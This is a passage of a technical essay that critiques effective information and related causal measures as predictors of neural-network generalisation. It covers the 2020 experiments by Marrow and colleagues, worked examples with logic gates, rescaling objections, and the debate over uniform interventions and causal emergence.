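| AND: a, with b on 99% of the time | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| AND: a, with b on 50% of the time | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| AND: a, with b on 1% of the time | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
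| XOR: a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For AND, the strength of the connection from a to y is the fraction of the time that b is on, because a determines y when b is on and has no effect otherwise. Cutting is also the only one of the four methods that assigns a nonzero value to an XOR input considered alone. This makes it a good way to find the connections that a network relies on for a given data set.

The strengths of individual connections don't always sum to their joint strength, though. Each XOR connection has a strength of 1 bit, but the two together also have a strength of only 1 bit. When connections are redundant, their joint strength can instead exceed the sum. Janzing and colleagues describe a one-bit message sent along several wires to a decoder that takes a majority vote. With five wires, cutting any two has no effect, so someone who tested the wires one at a time would conclude that none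 of them mattered, even though cutting all five destroys the whole bit.

Causal measures can also disagree completely about the same unit. Take XOR again, but let a and b both copy a fair coin x, so that y is always off. Here are five answers to the question of how much a influences y:

- The recorded mutual information is 0 bits, because y never varies.
- If an experimenter sets a at random and leaves b alone, y does vary, but a on its own is no help in predicting it. The score is again 0 bits.
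- With b held fixed, the information flow from a to y is 1 bit.
- Cutting the connection gives 1 bit, because y becomes random.
- The causal information gain is −1 bit.

The last measure comes from *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (2023). It is the entropy of y when the system runs normally, minus the average entropy of y after someone sets a. Here y goes from completely predictable to completely unpredictable, so the gain is negative. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) notes that mutual information can never be negative.

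None of these answers is a mistake, because they address different questions. 1 bit is a sensible answer to whether the network needs the connection from a to behave as it does, even though someone controlling a alone could not steer y. Janzing and colleagues accept that the right measure may depend heavily on its purpose, and they don't claim that measures which break their conditions are inappropriate. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) adds that the strength of a connection should not be read as a unit's contribution to the outcome.

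### Actual and potential influence

An experimenter who intervenes on a cause must also decide how often to set it to each value. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the influence a cause has in practice from the influence it could have. If nothing confounds cause and effect, the mutual information between them measures the actual influence when the cause takes each value as often as it usually does. The potential influence is the channel capacity, which is the highest mutual information that any choice of frequencies can produce. For the clerk who wrongly recorded one coin toss in ten, the capacity is 0.53 bits, which only a fair coin reaches.

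Paul Griffiths and colleagues drew a similar distinction in biology in 2015. They proposed a measure of causal specificity based on the mutual information between interventions on a cause and their effects. Weber (2017) recounts in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?* that they used it to test claims that genes are more specific causes than other cellular mechanisms, such as alternative splicing, which lets a cell make different products from one gene. The answer can depend on whether actual or potential influence is meant. A stretch of DNA that is identical in every cell of a body explains none of the differences between those cells, so its actual influence on them is zero, but its potential influence may be very large because changing it could change the cells in many ways.

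Janzing and colleagues prefer actual influence to capacity, because capacity includes the effects of values that rarely or never occur, which are hard to estimate from limited data. This objection is weaker for neural networks, where an experimenter can produce a rare value as often as needed.

Effective information measures potential, since it uses uniformly random settings regardless of the data. However, these settings don't always give the most information possible. For AND, setting a and b uniformly at random gives 0.81 bits between the pair and y, while settings that turn y on half the time give 1 bit. *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), an earlier paper by Hoel, compares the most information a system's causal structure can convey with the capacity of a channel.

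The AND unit shows how the choice affects predictions about new data. Suppose b is on 1% of the time in the training data and 99% of the time in later data. The actual influence of a is 0.005 bits on the training data, far below the 0.96 bits it will have later. With a and b set uniformly at random, the score is 0.31 bits both before and after the change. We can correctly infer from that score that a can matter, but the score would be the same if b were still rarely on. Predicting the 0.96 bits requires knowing both the mechanism and how often b will be on.

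## What is effective information, and what did it show in trained networks?

Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns introduced effective information (EI) in 2003 to measure how strongly one part of a complex system affects another. Hoel and colleagues later applied it to networks of on-off switches and to graphs. In 2020, Marrow and colleagues adapted it to the layers of a neural network. They hold that generalisation must be a function of causal structure.

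### Randomising a layer

If L1 is one layer and L2 is the next:

EI = I(L1;L2) | do(L1 = H^max)

H^max is the maximum-entropy distribution. Every unit in L1 gets a random value from its range, with all values equally likely and each unit's value independent of the others. To estimate EI:

1. Choose a number B and divide the range of the activation function into B equal bins. For a sigmoid, the range is 0 to 1.
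2. Draw a random value for every unit in L1.
3. Apply the trained weights and the activation function, and record the activations in L2.
4. Bin the values in both layers to get each layer's state, as in the information-plane experiments.
5. Repeat this many times, count how often each state of L1 occurs with each state of L2, and compute the mutual information from the counts.

If a single connection copies its input exactly, the input bin determines the output bin. With 8 bins, its effective information (EI) is therefore log₂(8) = 3 bits. A connection with a weight of zero gives the same output for every input, so its EI is 0 bits.

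The calculation uses no training or test examples, and the random settings rule out confounding. Marrow and colleagues go too far, though, when they describe the noise as an unbiased sample of the layer's possible states and say that EI therefore reflects how the network transmits out-of-distribution data. Independent, uniform noise is only one distribution, and a self-driving car's network won't produce it in its hidden layers when the car goes from a sunny park to a city at night.

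### The most informative weight

Marrow and colleagues began with one unit feeding another, and measured EI at different weights. EI is low when the weight is close to zero, because the second unit barely responds to the first. It rises as the weight increases, reaches a peak and then falls. They put the peak at a weight of e (about 2.72) for a sigmoid, coth(1) (about 1.31) for tanh and 1 for ReLU. The curves had the same shape with 8, 16, 32 or 64 bins. Because EI falls beyond the peak, Marrow and colleagues suggest that the most important weights in a network may not be the largest.

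EI falls when the weights of sigmoid and tanh units are large, because the units saturate, just as ordinary mutual information did in Saxe and colleagues' model with a single tanh unit.

A ReLU unit has no upper limit, so it can't saturate in this way. The weight at which its effective information peaks depends on the range chosen for the measurement. *Source code for deep_ei*, the software that accompanies the paper, uses a default range of 0 to 10 for ReLU activations, both for the noise and for the outputs. With a weight of 1, the outputs fill that range exactly. With a weight of ½, they fill only half the bins, and with a weight of 2, half the outputs fall above the range. If the output range had been 0 to 20, with the same number of bins, the peak would have been at a weight of 2. The peak at 1 is therefore no evidence of which connections matter in a ReLU network, where one can also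 rescale weights between layers without changing the network's outputs.

### Splitting the score into parts

In a layer with several units, EI depends on how strong the connections are and how much they interfere with one another. Marrow and colleagues define four further scores:

Sensitivity = Σ I(i;j) | do(i = H^max)

Degeneracy = Sensitivity − EI

EI_parts = Σ I(i;j) | do(L1 = H^max)

φ_feedforward = EI − EI_parts

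Sensitivity and EI_parts are both sums over every pair of a unit i in L1 and a unit j in L2. To compute sensitivity, the experimenter randomises one unit at a time and holds the others at zero, which gives the total that the connections would transmit if each worked alone. To compute EI_parts, the experimenter randomises the whole layer at once, so noise from the other units interferes with each pair.

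Degeneracy is meant to measure the information lost when connections overlap. Marrow and colleagues call a layer degenerate if it is hard to trace a disturbance in its output back to its source. The last score, feedforward integrated information, is meant to measure what the units do jointly. Its name comes from integrated information theory, which Tononi developed as a theory of consciousness. The usual measures in that theory are zero for any feedforward network, because such networks have no loops, so Marrow and colleagues needed a new one.

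On-off units make it possible to check these definitions by hand. In bits:

| Layer | EI | Sensitivity | Degeneracy | EI_parts | φ_feedforward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate copies: y₁ = a, y₂ = b | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| y = a XOR b | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| y = a AND b | 0.811 | 0 | −0.811 | 0.623 | 0.189 |
| y = a OR b | 0.811 | 2 | 1.189 | 0.623 | 0.189 |
| One unit copied twice: y₁ = a, y₂ = a | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

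The first two rows come out as intended. Separate copies don't interfere and have no joint effect, and XOR's effect is entirely joint. The joint score for AND is also sensible. Each input alone provides 0.311 bits about the output, for a total of 0.623 bits (after rounding), and together they provide 0.811 bits. The remaining 0.189 bits require knowing both inputs.

Sensitivity works badly for AND. With either input held at zero, y is off whatever the value of the other, so neither connection seems to transmit anything. Degeneracy is then negative, which makes no sense for a measure of lost information. OR is the same rule as AND with on and off swapped throughout, yet its degeneracy is 2 bits higher. The difference comes entirely from holding the other input at zero, and holding it at one would swap the two scores. The networks in the 2020 paper had no biases, which an AND unit needs, but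 most networks have them.

The bigger problem is in the last row, where a single unit feeds two outputs and its value can be recovered perfectly from either one. This layer isn't degenerate by the verbal definition, but the formula gives it a degeneracy of 1 bit because sensitivity counts the same bit once for each output. EI_parts also counts it twice. Marrow and colleagues write that EI and EI_parts are identical if a layer has only one unit, and also if each unit receives only one connection. This layer meets both conditions, yet the two scores differ by 1 bit. Marrow and colleagues also interpret a negative φ_feedforward as a sign of mostly noisy joint effects, but this layer has no noise, and its φ_feedforward is negative because both outputs carry the same bit.

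This double counting matters in real networks, where each unit normally feeds every unit in the next layer. In a layer that connects 25 units to 6, sensitivity is a sum of 150 terms. With 8 bins per unit, EI can't exceed 18 bits, because the six outputs can hold at most 3 bits each. A high degeneracy score in such a layer may reflect the number of connections more than lost information.

### Why wide layers are a problem

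The number of states grows exponentially with the number of units. With 8 bins per unit, a layer of six units has 8⁶ = 262,144 states, and two such layers have about 69 billion possible pairs of states. Even with two bins per unit, a layer of 100 units has about 10³⁰ states, which is too many to count by random sampling.

Marrow and colleagues tested how many samples they needed for layers between two and six units wide, using 8 bins. The estimate of EI first rose, then fell, and levelled off by 10 million samples. They describe the full EI of a layer as "in general a much harder problem" than EI_parts, which needs only a small table of B² cells for each pair of units. Even EI_parts can take millions of samples with 256 bins. For larger layers, they estimated it from 100,000 samples, 200,000 and so on up to 2 million, and then fitted a curve to predict the value at 10¹⁵ samples:

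EI_parts(s) = A/s^α + C

Here s is the number of samples, A and α set how fast the estimate falls, and C is the value it approaches.

One of the layers in their experiments has 25 inputs, far more than the six in the widest of these tests. With 8 bins, it would have about 4 × 10²² input states, so 10 million samples would hardly ever produce the same state twice. Each state would then appear to determine the output exactly, because it occurred only once. The calculation would give the entropy of the outputs, which is higher than the mutual information between the binned layers. EI values for this layer therefore need extra caution.

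EI also depends on the choice of bins, as I(X;T) did in the information-plane experiments. Marrow and colleagues write that EI converges given enough samples and bins, and that this contradicts the idea that mutual information in a deterministic network is always infinite. But their evidence that the number of bins stops mattering comes from EI_parts, in a layer connecting 30 units to 30. For any one pair in that layer, the other 29 inputs act as noise, which keeps the score finite. The full EI has no such noise. For the connection that copies its input exactly, EI is 3 bits with 8 bins and 6 bits with 64, and each further doubling of the bins adds another bit. Keeping the bins fixed at least makes it possible to compare the same layer at different times.

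### EI during training

Marrow and colleagues measured EI in two kinds of network. One was the iris network described earlier, with layers of 4, 5, 5 and 3 units. The other had layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5 units and was trained on a reduced version of MNIST. They shrank the digit images from 28 × 28 pixels to 5 × 5 and kept only the digits 0 to 4, because measuring EI accurately would otherwise have required too much computation. In the main experiments, both networks used sigmoid units without biases. The team trained the iris networks for 4,000 epochs and the MNIST networks for 500, with three runs per task from different starting weights. Each EI measurement used 10 million noise samples.

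EI changed most while the loss was falling fastest, which Marrow and colleagues describe as a qualitative observation. Versions with tanh and ReLU units behaved similarly, though the details differed.

The match with the loss is weak evidence that EI is specifically related to learning. Gradient descent changes the weights most where the loss is steepest, so almost any quantity calculated from the weights would tend to change most then. Comparing EI with a much simpler quantity, such as the average size of the weights, would show whether EI adds anything.

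### Paths in the causal plane

Marrow and colleagues then plotted each layer's sensitivity against its degeneracy throughout training, in a plot they call the causal plane. EI is zero on the diagonal, where sensitivity and degeneracy are equal, and increases as a layer moves towards higher sensitivity. A layer that moves parallel to the diagonal keeps the same EI.

Layers in the iris networks mostly moved along the diagonal and stayed close to one another, while layers in the MNIST networks moved further and took different paths. Many layers, especially hidden and output layers, first became more sensitive and later more degenerate. Marrow and colleagues conclude that a network's causal structure adapts to its task, and that MNIST requires more adaptation because it is harder.

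That may be right, but the networks differ as well as the tasks, so this comparison can't establish it. The first layer of weights has 150 connections in the MNIST network and 20 in the iris network. Sensitivity is a sum over connections, so we would expect it to move more in the bigger network even if the tasks were equally hard. Training networks of the same size on both tasks would remove this problem.

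They also tested versions of the MNIST network with one and five hidden layers, both of which learned the task as accurately as the original. The layers of the shallow network moved a long way across the plane, while all five hidden layers of the deep one barely moved. Marrow and colleagues conclude that the plane reveals redundant layers, which add nothing to the causal structure.

The extra layers were redundant in the sense that a network without them could learn the task, but the trained network may still depend on them. It has no skip connections, so everything that distinguishes a 3 from a 4 has to pass through all five layers to affect the output. If none of the five moves much, their positions don't show where the network tells the digits apart.

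Feedforward integrated information was also higher in the MNIST networks than in the iris networks. Marrow and colleagues suggest that recognising digits requires more joint effects, whereas a nearly linear rule is enough to separate most irises. Layer width is again an alternative explanation, because φ_feedforward can increase with the number of inputs even when the rule stays the same. Suppose an output unit takes a majority vote among an odd number of fair coins. EI is 1 bit however many coins there are, but φ_feedforward is zero with one coin, 0.43 bits with three and 0.53 bits with 25, because each coin matters less when there are more of them.

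### EI stayed flat as the networks overfitted

Marrow and colleagues report that EI "was generally flat across all layers" late in training, when performance on the training and test data diverged. The layers also moved less in the causal plane during this period. These results are the most relevant to predicting generalisation.

They take this to mean that the information in the causal structure stopped changing once the network had fitted the task properly. This fits their broader hypothesis that layers develop distinct causal structures while the network learns something useful, and that this may help it generalise.

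The same result can be read as a failure of the measure, because EI did not reflect whatever the networks lost or failed to gain on test data during this period. A network's weights determine its output for every input, so if the gap between its training and test performance changed, the weights must have changed, and with them the way the units depend on one another. EI is a single number for each layer, and it can stay the same while those dependencies change.

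NAND gives the opposite output to AND for every input, but all five scores in the table above are the same for both. If training turned one into the other, every answer would flip and no point in the causal plane would move. The calculation of EI doesn't use the labels, so EI can't distinguish a correct rule from its opposite.

On this evidence, the second reading is better, at least for predicting the generalisation gap, because we can't estimate the gap's size from a quantity that stays flat while the gap grows. EI might still be useful for other comparisons. For instance, networks that end up generalising well might have reached a different level of EI before overfitting began.

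Marrow and colleagues did not test this. They did not report whether EI correlates with test accuracy across networks, and three runs per task would be too few to detect a correlation reliably. They support their hypothesis with three observations: layers differentiate less on the simpler task, they stop differentiating or slow down once the network has fitted its task, and redundant layers generally don't differentiate. None of these compares a network that generalises well with one that generalises badly. An obvious experiment would be to train some networks on correct labels and others on random ones until both fit their training data perfectly, then compare their EI. On their software's page on PyPI, an online index of Python packages, they invite others to try new data sets and architectures, and write that there are many experiments they haven't had time to do.

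A different quantity with the same name didn't stay flat. torch-foresight's *Effective Information*, an undated page of software documentation, defines EI from the weights alone, without injecting any noise. The software first turns each unit's outgoing weights into probabilities that add up to 1. It then calculates how far each unit's distribution is from the average one:

EI = (1/N) · Σ D_KL[ W_i ‖ ⟨W⟩ ]

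N is the number of units, W_i is the distribution for unit i, and ⟨W⟩ is the average over all units. D_KL is relative entropy, the same measure of difference between distributions that Janzing and colleagues used to measure the effect of cutting connections. With two units, EI is 1 bit if each sends all its output to a different target and 0 if both send it to the same one.

In a network with no hidden layers, this score rose quickly, fell and levelled off, then rose slowly while training loss kept falling and test loss increased. That late rise looks more promising as a sign of overfitting, but it is one example in a very small network, and the calculation ignores the activation functions. The result also shows that claims about how "effective information" behaves during training need to specify the version.

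### Later uses of EI

Researchers have since changed EI to avoid the problems with bins. *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence* (2022) treats a network's output as the centre of a bell curve whose width comes from the network's prediction error. This assumed noise makes the mutual information finite. Researchers can then approximate EI from the network's derivatives, which describe how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. This is much more practical for wide networks. However, EI now depends on the data. If the prediction error falls, the assumed noise shrinks and EI rises, even if the derivatives stay the same. A correlation between this version of EI and accuracy would therefore result partly from how EI is defined.

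*Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing whether high EI helps networks to generalise. It builds on Hoel's theory of causal emergence, which holds that a coarser description of a system can have stronger causal relationships than a detailed one. In one of the paper's examples, merging seven of a system's eight states into one raises EI from 0.55 bits to 1 bit.

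NIS+ is a system that learns to predict a time series. One part compresses the data into a few numbers, a second predicts how these numbers will change, and a third converts the prediction back into the original form. Training aims to maximise the second part's EI while keeping the prediction error low. To imitate setting the states uniformly at random, training gives more weight to rare states and less to common ones. NIS+ also trains a network to run the predictions backwards, because EI is high when both the next state and the previous one can be inferred from each state.

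One experiment used a simulated epidemic in which people are susceptible, infected or recovered. The networks received noisy measurements of the proportions who were susceptible and infected. One version of the training data left out all cases in which less than a third of the population was still susceptible, but the test data included them. NIS+ predicted the epidemic ten steps ahead more accurately than the same system trained without maximising EI, and its advantage over the alternatives was larger when part of the training data was missing.

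This is evidence about performance on unfamiliar inputs, which the 2020 experiments didn't provide, but it is hard to attribute the improvement to EI. Giving rare states more weight could help at the edges of the data simply because the network trains more on them. Yang and colleagues also applied the same techniques to two standard types of network, and neither did as well as NIS+. They conclude that NIS+ needs its particular invertible design, so the techniques for raising EI weren't enough on their own. They also used EI as a training goal, so the experiment doesn't show whether measuring EI in finished networks would identify the ones that generalise best.

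The theoretical paper *Emergence via Phase Transitions* (2026) predicts that, during grokking, EI is low while a network is memorising its training data and higher once it has found a general solution. It attributes the low EI to competition between several mechanisms, which acts as noise. This prediction doesn't transfer directly to the 2020 measure, which injects noise into a layer of a network with fixed weights. Such a network always gives the same output for the same injected values, so there is no such competition.

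Other recent work has kept the idea of comparing a whole with its parts but dropped the interventions. *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024) uses a score for the information that units share or carry only as a group. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, use a score called Ψ:

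Ψ = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) − Σ I(Y_t^i;V_{t+1})

V_t summarises the network's activity at time t in three numbers, and Y_t^i is the activity of unit i. Ψ is high if the summary predicts its own future better than the individual units do when their separate contributions are added up. Rajpal and Goodman compare this to a flock of birds, where the centre of the flock is a better guide to its direction than any single bird. The formula has the same form as φ_feedforward and likewise counts information several times if several units share it.

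Rajpal and Goodman trained networks to predict the next step of a ten-dimensional signal generated by a simple three-dimensional system. The recurrent part stayed fixed, and its activity passed through a trained narrow layer, the bottleneck. Only networks with the bottleneck could predict systems they had never seen in training. During training, Ψ first fell and then rose, while the prediction error fell throughout. They report that higher Ψ went with better generalisation.

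The 2020 paper lacked this kind of comparison across trained networks. However, both Ψ and prediction error were higher on harder tasks, so the relationship is informative only among networks trained on equally difficult tasks. The relationship also comes from recorded activity, so if it holds up, it will be evidence for an input-response measure, even though Rajpal and Goodman call what Ψ measures "causal emergence".

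## Must generalisation depend on a network's causal structure?

The 2020 experiments were too small to link effective information (EI) to generalisation, but Marrow and colleagues also argued, without relying on experiments, that generalisation depends on causal structure by definition. If they are right, a disappointing result for EI means only that researchers need a better causal measure.

### The argument in steps

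Put in order, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Generalisation is how a network performs on inputs it wasn't trained on, including data sets nobody has put together yet.
2. The network's mechanisms (its connections, weights and activation functions) determine its response to every possible input.
3. Those mechanisms stay the same whichever data set someone runs through the network.
4. The mutual information between a layer and the input changes when the frequencies of the inputs change.
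5. Generalisation must therefore be a function of causal structure, and scores that depend on the data miss what matters.

Marrow and colleagues stated the last step slightly more cautiously in the published paper than in the preprint of two months earlier. In the preprint, they wrote that understanding generalisation requires a focus on what is invariant across data sets. In the published version, they wrote that understanding it "fully" requires this focus.

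Steps 2 and 3 are right. Anyone who knows all the weights, biases and activation functions can calculate the network's output for any input, including new ones. Two networks with the same mechanisms therefore give the same output for every input, so they will get the same score on any given test.

However, this gives no special support to causal measures. A list of the weights also determines how the network will do on a given test, and so does a table of its outputs for every possible input. The average weight doesn't depend on a data set either, once training is over, but that doesn't mean it has to track generalisation. Like the average weight, EI is a summary of the mechanisms, and calculating it discards most of the detail.

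### Accuracy also depends on the task

The first problem with step 5 is that accuracy has three ingredients:

accuracy = Σ p(x) · c(x)

Here p(x) is how often input x occurs, and c(x) is 1 if the network's answer matches the correct label and 0 otherwise. The mechanisms determine the network's answers, but not the frequencies or the labels.

Suppose a network recognises 95% of cats and 60% of dogs. Its accuracy is 91.5% on a collection of 90% cats and 10% dogs, but 63.5% if those proportions are reversed. A score that is the same for both collections can't predict this difference on its own. Mutual information changes with the data, but this isn't necessarily a fault, because accuracy does too.

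One could reply that the 2020 argument concerns generalisation across all data sets, not accuracy on any particular one. But generalisation across all data sets depends on how much each one counts. If there are two classes and every possible labelling of the new inputs counts equally, then for each input, half the labellings match the network's output. Every network therefore averages exactly 50% accuracy, whatever its causal structure.

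Labels can change the result far more than frequencies do. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 photographs, first with the correct labels and then with random ones. One network, with about 1.6 million weights, reached 100% training accuracy both times. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on the correct labels and 9.78% after training on random ones, about what guessing among ten classes would give. They didn't adjust the training settings for the random labels, and training took only slightly longer. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a bigger network reached 95.20% training accuracy on about a million images randomly labelled with 1,000 classes.

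The two CIFAR-10 networks had different trained weights, and therefore different causal structures, so the comparison doesn't contradict the 2020 argument. It does rule out explanations based on anything the two had in common, such as their design, size, training method or training accuracy. Zhang and colleagues make this point about uniform stability, which measures how much a training algorithm's result can change when someone replaces a single example. Uniform stability doesn't depend on the labels, so it can't distinguish the network that generalised from the one that didn't. This objection doesn't apply to EI, which is calculated from the trained weights, because the labels helped to set those weights. But it is strange that Marrow and colleagues cite this experiment when they recommend looking for what is invariant across data sets, since changing only the labels was enough to destroy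 generalisation.

The network trained on random labels poses a further problem for the argument, because its generalisation gap depends on which labels we score it against. Against random labels, it gets 100% on its training images and about 10% on new ones, a gap of about 90 points. Against the correct labels, it gets about 10% on both, because a random label matches the correct one about one time in ten. The weights are the same in both cases, so generalisation can be a function of causal structure only once the task is fixed.

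### Different mechanisms, same function

Even with the task fixed, networks that differ internally can compute the same function. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) call two sets of weights observationally equivalent if they give the same output for every input. Networks with equivalent weights generalise identically on every task.

For a small example, take an input x between 0 and 1, one hidden ReLU unit and one ReLU output:

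y = ReLU(w₂ · ReLU(w₁ · x))

If both weights are 1, y equals x. If we change the weights to ½ and 2, the first halves the signal and the second doubles it, so y still equals x. We measure the EI of each connection by setting the unit it comes from to values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For every unit, we divide that range into eight equal bins and put any larger value in the top bin.

- With a weight of 1, every input bin has its own output bin, which gives 3 bits.
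- With a weight of ½, the outputs reach only the lowest four bins, which gives 2 bits.
- With a weight of 2, the top bin receives 9/16 of the outputs and the other seven receive 1/16 each, so the entropy of the output is 2.2 bits. Half the time, the input bin leaves two output bins equally likely, so we subtract half a bit and get 1.7 bits.

The change of weights therefore lowers the two scores from 3 bits each to 2 and 1.7 bits, and their total from 6 to 3.7 bits, while the network still computes exactly the same function.

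This depends a little on the binning. Marrow and colleagues write that they "evenly bin the activation range", but they give no upper limit for ReLU and no rule for values beyond it, so we assumed the top-bin rule used here. If we instead discard the outputs above 1, or give them a bin of their own, a weight of 2 scores 2 bits. Using their software's default range of 0–10 instead of 0–1 makes no difference as long as the noise and the bins both use it.

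An analyst could avoid the problem by fitting the bins and the noise to the values each unit can take. The rescaled hidden unit never goes above ½, so its eight bins would cover 0 to ½, and both connections would score 3 bits again. But the analyst would then have to know which inputs the network can receive, and EI was supposed to work without that information.

Rescaling shows that EI can change while generalisation must stay the same. This doesn't refute the claim that generalisation is a function of causal structure, since a function can give the same value for many different structures.

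Dinh and colleagues raised the same objection to a different predictor, the sharpness of a minimum. A minimum is a setting of the weights where the loss is no higher than at nearby settings. It is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it steeply. Many researchers suspected that networks at flat minima generalise better.

Suppose the two-weight network has one training example, with an input of 1 and a correct output of 1. The squared error is (w₁w₂ − 1)², which is zero for weights of (1, 1), (½, 2) and (1/10, 10). The curvature in the steepest direction at these settings is 4, 8.5 and about 200 respectively. More generally, Dinh and colleagues prove that in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, for any minimum with some curvature, there is another that computes the same function and is as sharp as we like. They also show that every minimum is infinitely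 flat under an older definition, which measures flatness by the volume of the surrounding region with nearly the same loss.

These proofs show that sharpness can't determine generalisation under these definitions. Sharpness might still correlate with generalisation in ordinarily trained networks, because training may rarely end at such lopsided weights. EI might also correlate with generalisation in those networks, but that would have to be shown by experiment, not by the argument from definitions.

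Sigmoid units, which the main 2020 experiments used, can't be rescaled in this way. But in any feedforward network, we can replace a hidden unit with two copies, each with half the outgoing weight, without changing the network's outputs. Suppose the unit feeds one output with a weight of 1, and an experimenter sets hidden units only to 0 or 1. With the original unit, the output receives 0 or 1, and EI is 1 bit. With two copies set independently, the output receives 0, ½ or 1, and EI is 1.5 bits. The extra half-bit comes from settings where the copies have different values, which never happens when the network processes an input.

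### Are uniform interventions the right ones?

Many of the settings used to measure EI are impossible in this sense. The iris network from 2020 has four inputs and five units in its first hidden layer. Across all possible inputs, including measurements of flowers that don't exist, the activations of those five units form a surface of at most four dimensions in a five-dimensional space. Five independent random numbers have zero probability of landing exactly on that surface. With coarse bins, some random settings will share a bin with an activation pattern that an input can produce, but others may be far from any such pattern. The EI of the next layer therefore includes responses to activations that no input could cause, and these responses don't affect performance in or out of distribution.

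Most of the published dispute over uniform interventions concerns Hoel's theory of causal emergence. In the eight-state example from the last section, merging seven states raised EI to 1 bit. Suppose those seven states lead at random to one another, while the eighth always leads to itself. An experimenter who chooses uniformly among the states picks the eighth one time in eight before the merger and half the time after it. Picking it half the time in the original system would also give 1 bit, without merging anything, so the whole increase comes from the change in the intervention distribution.

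In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, Dewhurst (2020) argues that EI can show only that a coarse description is more useful for explanation and prediction. He says it can't show that the coarse level has causal powers of its own, because coarse-graining changes only how we describe the system, and any intervention at the coarse level is also an intervention on the details underneath. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey of this research, links his critique to the concern that there is no empirical basis for preferring the uniform distribution to others.

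The survey also reports an objection that merging states can make interventions ambiguous. For example, the effect of raising total cholesterol on heart disease depends on which kind of cholesterol goes up. Averaging over the possibilities with equal weight gives an arbitrary answer. Binning a network's activations creates the same ambiguity. With the weight of 2 above, the lowest input bin leads equally often to two output bins, but only because the noise is uniform within the bin. If real activations in that bin were always in its lower half, the output would always be in the lowest bin.

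On the other side, Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, examined about a dozen measures of causation from fields including philosophy, psychology and genetics. They found cases of causal emergence with every measure, and under several ways of choosing interventions, except with EI when they used observed frequencies. By the data processing inequality, merging states cannot increase mutual information if the frequencies of the original states stay fixed, an objection they credit to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Their reply therefore defends causal emergence better than it defends EI. It also has limited relevance to trained networks. An ordinary trained feedforward network has no randomness, and they found that the detailed description of such a system usually has the stronger causal relationships.

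By 2025, Hoel was treating the uniform assumption as a weakness of his earlier theory. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, lists the reliance on EI, with assumptions such as this one, among two outstanding issues. He builds a new version on two simpler quantities, for a cause c and an effect e:

sufficiency = P(e | c)

necessity = 1 − P(e | some other cause occurs instead of c)

He still uses uniform interventions in his calculations. He gives the example of a unit that copies its own value, so once it is on, it stays on. Recordings of this unit would never include it being off, so nobody could learn from them whether it has to be on now to be on at the next step. This is a good reason to intervene, but not to use equal frequencies, since any experiment that sometimes turns the unit off will give the right answer.

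The frequencies do matter for necessity in other cases. Suppose y = a AND b, and both inputs are off. Two of the three other settings also turn y off. If the three are equally common, the necessity of having both inputs off is 1/3. If both inputs are on in 98% of the other cases, it is 0.98. Comolatti and Hoel acknowledge that someone has to specify these frequencies to calculate necessity, but not sufficiency. In a deterministic network, though, each layer's state determines the next, so sufficiency is always 1. Any difference between two such networks must therefore come from necessity, which depends on the chosen frequencies.

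Another defence is that a uniform distribution is neutral. Balduzzi (2011), in *Information, learning and falsification*, writes that any other choice would add data that don't belong to the system. This works for a system with a fixed list of states, but a neural network's activations are continuous. A ReLU unit's range has no upper limit, so no uniform distribution can cover it, and researchers have to choose where to cut it off. For a sigmoid unit, they have to choose whether to randomise the activation or the total input. An activation drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is within 0.1 of either end 20% of the time, compared with 78% if the total input is drawn uniformly between −10 and 10.

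Uniform noise is a reasonable convention for comparing connections on equal terms, but there is no reason specific to generalisation for choosing it. To predict how a network will handle a particular kind of unfamiliar data, it would make more sense to intervene with the activations those data produce, which requires knowing something about the data.

### Balduzzi's theorem is about learning algorithms

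Marrow and colleagues mention that EI is related to VC-entropy, a measure from statistical learning theory of how many different labellings a set of functions can fit. The link seems promising because VC-entropy appears in theorems that put an upper limit on a classifier's error on new data. They cite Balduzzi, who gives the proofs in a companion paper, *Falsification and future performance* (2011).

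Balduzzi treats a learning algorithm as a system with an input and an output. The input is a list of yes-or-no labels for l examples. The algorithm searches a set of functions for the one that fits those labels best, and its output is the training error of that function. V, the empirical VC-entropy, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of labellings the functions can fit perfectly. If an experimenter sets the labels uniformly at random, the effective information in a training error of zero is

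ei = l − V

This is the effective information of a single output, and averaging it over all outputs gives the mutual information between input and output.

With ten examples there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible labellings. If the functions can fit only 16 of them, V is 4 bits and ei is 6 bits. A perfect fit is then impressive, because the algorithm would have failed on 63 of every 64 labellings. If the functions can fit all 1,024, V is 10 bits and ei is zero, so a perfect fit is guaranteed and gives no reason to expect good performance on new examples. Balduzzi connects this to Karl Popper's view that a scientific theory is powerful because of the possibilities it rules out.

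The intervention in this theorem is to train on random labels, which Zhang and colleagues did five years later. Their networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, which suggests that V is close to its maximum for networks of this size and ei is close to zero. The theorem still holds, but it gives no useful guarantee for such networks, even though they generalise well when the labels are correct. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why it doesn't help to suppose that such networks can effectively learn only simple functions. If that were true, the classical theory would predict a small generalisation gap, and training error on the random labels would have been high.

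The theorem also gives no support to the 2020 measure, because a layer's inputs are activations, not training labels. The algorithm has high effective information (EI) if it could have fitted few labellings, but a layer's EI is high when different activations lead to different outputs. A layer that copies its inputs exactly therefore has the highest possible EI for its size, whether the network around it learned correct labels or random ones.

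## What do ablating units and scoring their information reveal?

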